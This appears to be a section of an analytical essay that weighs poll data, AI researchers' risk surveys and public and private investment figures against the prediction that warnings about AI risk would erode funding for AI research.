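*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,555 American adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 about federal funding for AI research. Respondents also rated AI scientists on qualities such as credibility, prudence and benefit to the country. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, at 2.33 out of 5 in 2025, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general.

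Walter and colleagues examined which opinions were associated with support for funding. In 2025, with the other ratings and political ideology held constant, each extra point for benefit was associated with 0.39 more support, each extra point for credibility with 0.24 more, and each extra point for prudence with 0.20 more.

If warnings lowered the public's rating of AI scientists' prudence by half a point, and if that rating actually affects support for funding, support would fall by 0.1 (0.5 × 0.20). But visible safety work would raise support at the same rate if it persuaded people that AI scientists were careful. Atkinson and Russell could each cite this relationship, because whether a warning raises or lowers support depends on whether people take it as evidence of care or of recklessness.

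The survey cannot show what causes what. The ratings and ideology together also explain only about 20 per cent of the variation in Americans' support for funding AI research in 2025, compared with 46 per cent for science in general.

In 2025, liberals were much keener than conservatives on funding science in general, but political ideology did not significantly predict support for funding AI research once people's opinions of AI scientists were taken into account. The White House's attacks on safety advocates came more than a year later and may have changed this.

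Worry about AI has not made Americans hostile to research spending in general. In Research!America's *2026 Survey Data for Advocacy* (2026), 68 per cent of adults wanted Congress to invest more taxpayers' money in science and technology. Research!America campaigns for such spending. Its question did not mention AI, so some of these adults may support funding for cancer research but not for a new language model.

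### American opinion from 2018 to 2026

Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI policy, has asked Americans the same question since 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who feel mainly concerned or excited about the increased use of AI in daily life:

| Year | Mainly excited | Both equally | Mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
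| 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 |
| 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 |
| 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 |
| 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 |
| 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became famous during that time, and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public, so the poll can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. Over the next three years, the warnings grew louder but the national figure hardly changed.

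The total was stable, but concern changed in opposite directions among younger and older adults. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 42 to 55 per cent, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47. Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the rise among younger adults. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026.

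Pew finished its 2026 survey of 3,488 people on 28 June, before companies disclosed the break-ins and before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, later polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent held this view, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

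Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February. That rises to 75 per cent (63 ÷ 84) if the 16 per cent of respondents who said they were not sure are left out. The two polls are too different to reveal a modest change in either direction, so they don't show that a summer of alarming news had no effect. Coxon's resignation may also have made people think AI more important, as Johnston's polling suggests, without changing whether they liked it.

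Few polls ask whether people support developing AI, though this is closer to Atkinson's concern than whether they worry about it. *Support for AI Development (2024)* quotes a 2018 survey in which 41 per cent of American adults supported it, 28 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent didn't know, which leaves about a fifth opposed. It also describes weekly surveys from 2020 to 2022, when average opinion was still on the supportive side. The questions in these surveys differ too much from recent ones about speed and concern for a comparison to show whether support has since fallen.

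*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports how AP-NORC's respondents rated several aims for the government. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Control clearly ranked higher, but people who put it first may still want AI research to continue.

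Polls by different organisations find high support for regulation. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In another Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China.

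The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never built. The institute has an interest in such results, but its figure for regulation is believable because organisations without that interest obtained similar ones. Its finding on superhuman AI has less independent support.

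Americans also distinguish between uses of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, while 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. These polls give politicians an incentive to regulate AI companies and keep data centres away from voters' homes, but much less incentive to cut grants for medical AI.

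### The opinions of AI researchers

Experts usually advise public agencies on which research proposals to fund, so AI researchers' opinions may affect their field's grants more directly than voters' opinions do. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed authors at leading AI conferences several times. Society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, according to 48 per cent of respondents in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2023.

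In that 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, published in 2026, over half did. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about its future, so the true shares could be lower. Still, it would be difficult to argue that outsiders imposed the fear on the field.

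Researchers are also much more hopeful than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do (2026)* reports that 33 per cent of practitioners and 10 per cent of the public view AI's long-term impact favourably. Pew's corresponding figures from 2025 were 56 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of the public. The levels differ, presumably because the two surveys recruited different kinds of experts, but in both surveys the experts were more than three times as likely as the public to hold a favourable view.

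Many researchers therefore expect AI to bring great benefits and also think there is a real chance of disaster, a combination of views that Russell defended in 2019. Fear does not seem to have driven out support among the people who know the technology best, although Atkinson's prediction assumed that it would.

### Investment and research budgets since 2015

AI funding has grown since Atkinson made his prediction. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, more than thirteen times the 2014 figure. The American government's civilian spending on AI research also rose quickly, though the amounts were far smaller.

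| Spending | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI, worldwide | under $20bn (2014) | $252bn (2024) |
| US federal AI research outside defence | about $0.56bn (2018) | about $1.8bn (2023) |
| Safety work: Musk's and Leverhulme's gifts, then the UK AI Security Institute | $25m over several years (2015) | £66m in one year (2025/26) |

Private investment, a narrower measure that excludes company takeovers, fell by 27 per cent in 2022, to about $92 billion, and fell again in 2023. The 2022 fall came before the public warnings from Hinton and Bengio, in a year when rising interest rates were hurting technology companies generally. The 2023 fall coincided with those warnings and with a statement in which hundreds of scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But investment in generative AI, which produces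 text and images, grew that year to nearly eight times its 2022 level. Investors had seen ChatGPT and were putting money into the kind of AI that had prompted the warnings, so the warnings are unlikely to explain the overall decline.

Public budgets are a better test of Atkinson's prediction, which was mainly about legislators. A White House report of October 2016 put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. Civilian spending grew by about 26 per cent a year from 2018 to 2023, but these later figures exclude defence and can't be compared directly with the 2015 figure. Some of the growth may be relabelling, since scientists who once sought funding for statistics had good reason to call the same work AI.

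More telling evidence comes from the Trump administration's budget request for 2026, which proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. The proposal would have kept the foundation's spending on AI roughly level while cutting nearly everything else. If politicians had been afraid of being remembered for funding AI, they could easily have used these cuts to stop.

Atkinson also predicted that the surviving money would go to controlling AI instead of enabling it. Safety research has grown. Britain gives one testing institute more in a year than Musk and Leverhulme together gave in 2015. But safety is still a small part of AI research. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy announced $10.9 million in joint grants for AI safety research. That equalled 0.6 per cent of federal civilian spending on AI research that year, so even ten such programmes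 would have come to only 6 per cent.

### Growth without the warnings

These figures refute the prediction that funding would dry up, at least up to 2026, but not the milder claim of January 2016 that alarm would erode support for research. Suppose that, without the warnings, American civilian spending on AI research would have grown by 30 per cent a year after 2018 instead of 26. It would have reached about $2.1 billion in 2023 (0.56 × 1.3⁵ ≈ 2.08), so the warnings would have cost the field nearly $300 million in that year alone. Nobody would have noticed the loss, because the official figures would still show spending more than tripling.

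Commercial success makes the effect of the warnings particularly hard to see. Companies invested because AI products began to work and customers paid for them, and governments also wanted to compete with China. Either motive could have outweighed a real loss of support caused by the warnings. Alarm might have done much more damage to a field with worse results, such as AI in the 1970s.

The warnings could also have increased investment in AI. Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared what others might build, and Anthropic's founders were worried about the dangers when they started what became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Alexander is right that this doesn't make the warnings an advertising campaign. But fear led some very capable and wealthy people to build more AI, which Atkinson did not predict and many of those giving the warnings probably did not want.

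Better evidence would have to compare people or institutions with different exposure to the warnings. An experiment could give some participants an extinction warning and then ask everyone to divide a fixed research budget between AI capabilities, AI safety and other sciences. Makarin and colleagues' work on nuclear power is a good model for studying legislators. They followed the same members of Congress before and after Chernobyl, and a similar study could test whether votes on AI research budgets changed after the warnings of 2023 or the resignation of September 2026.
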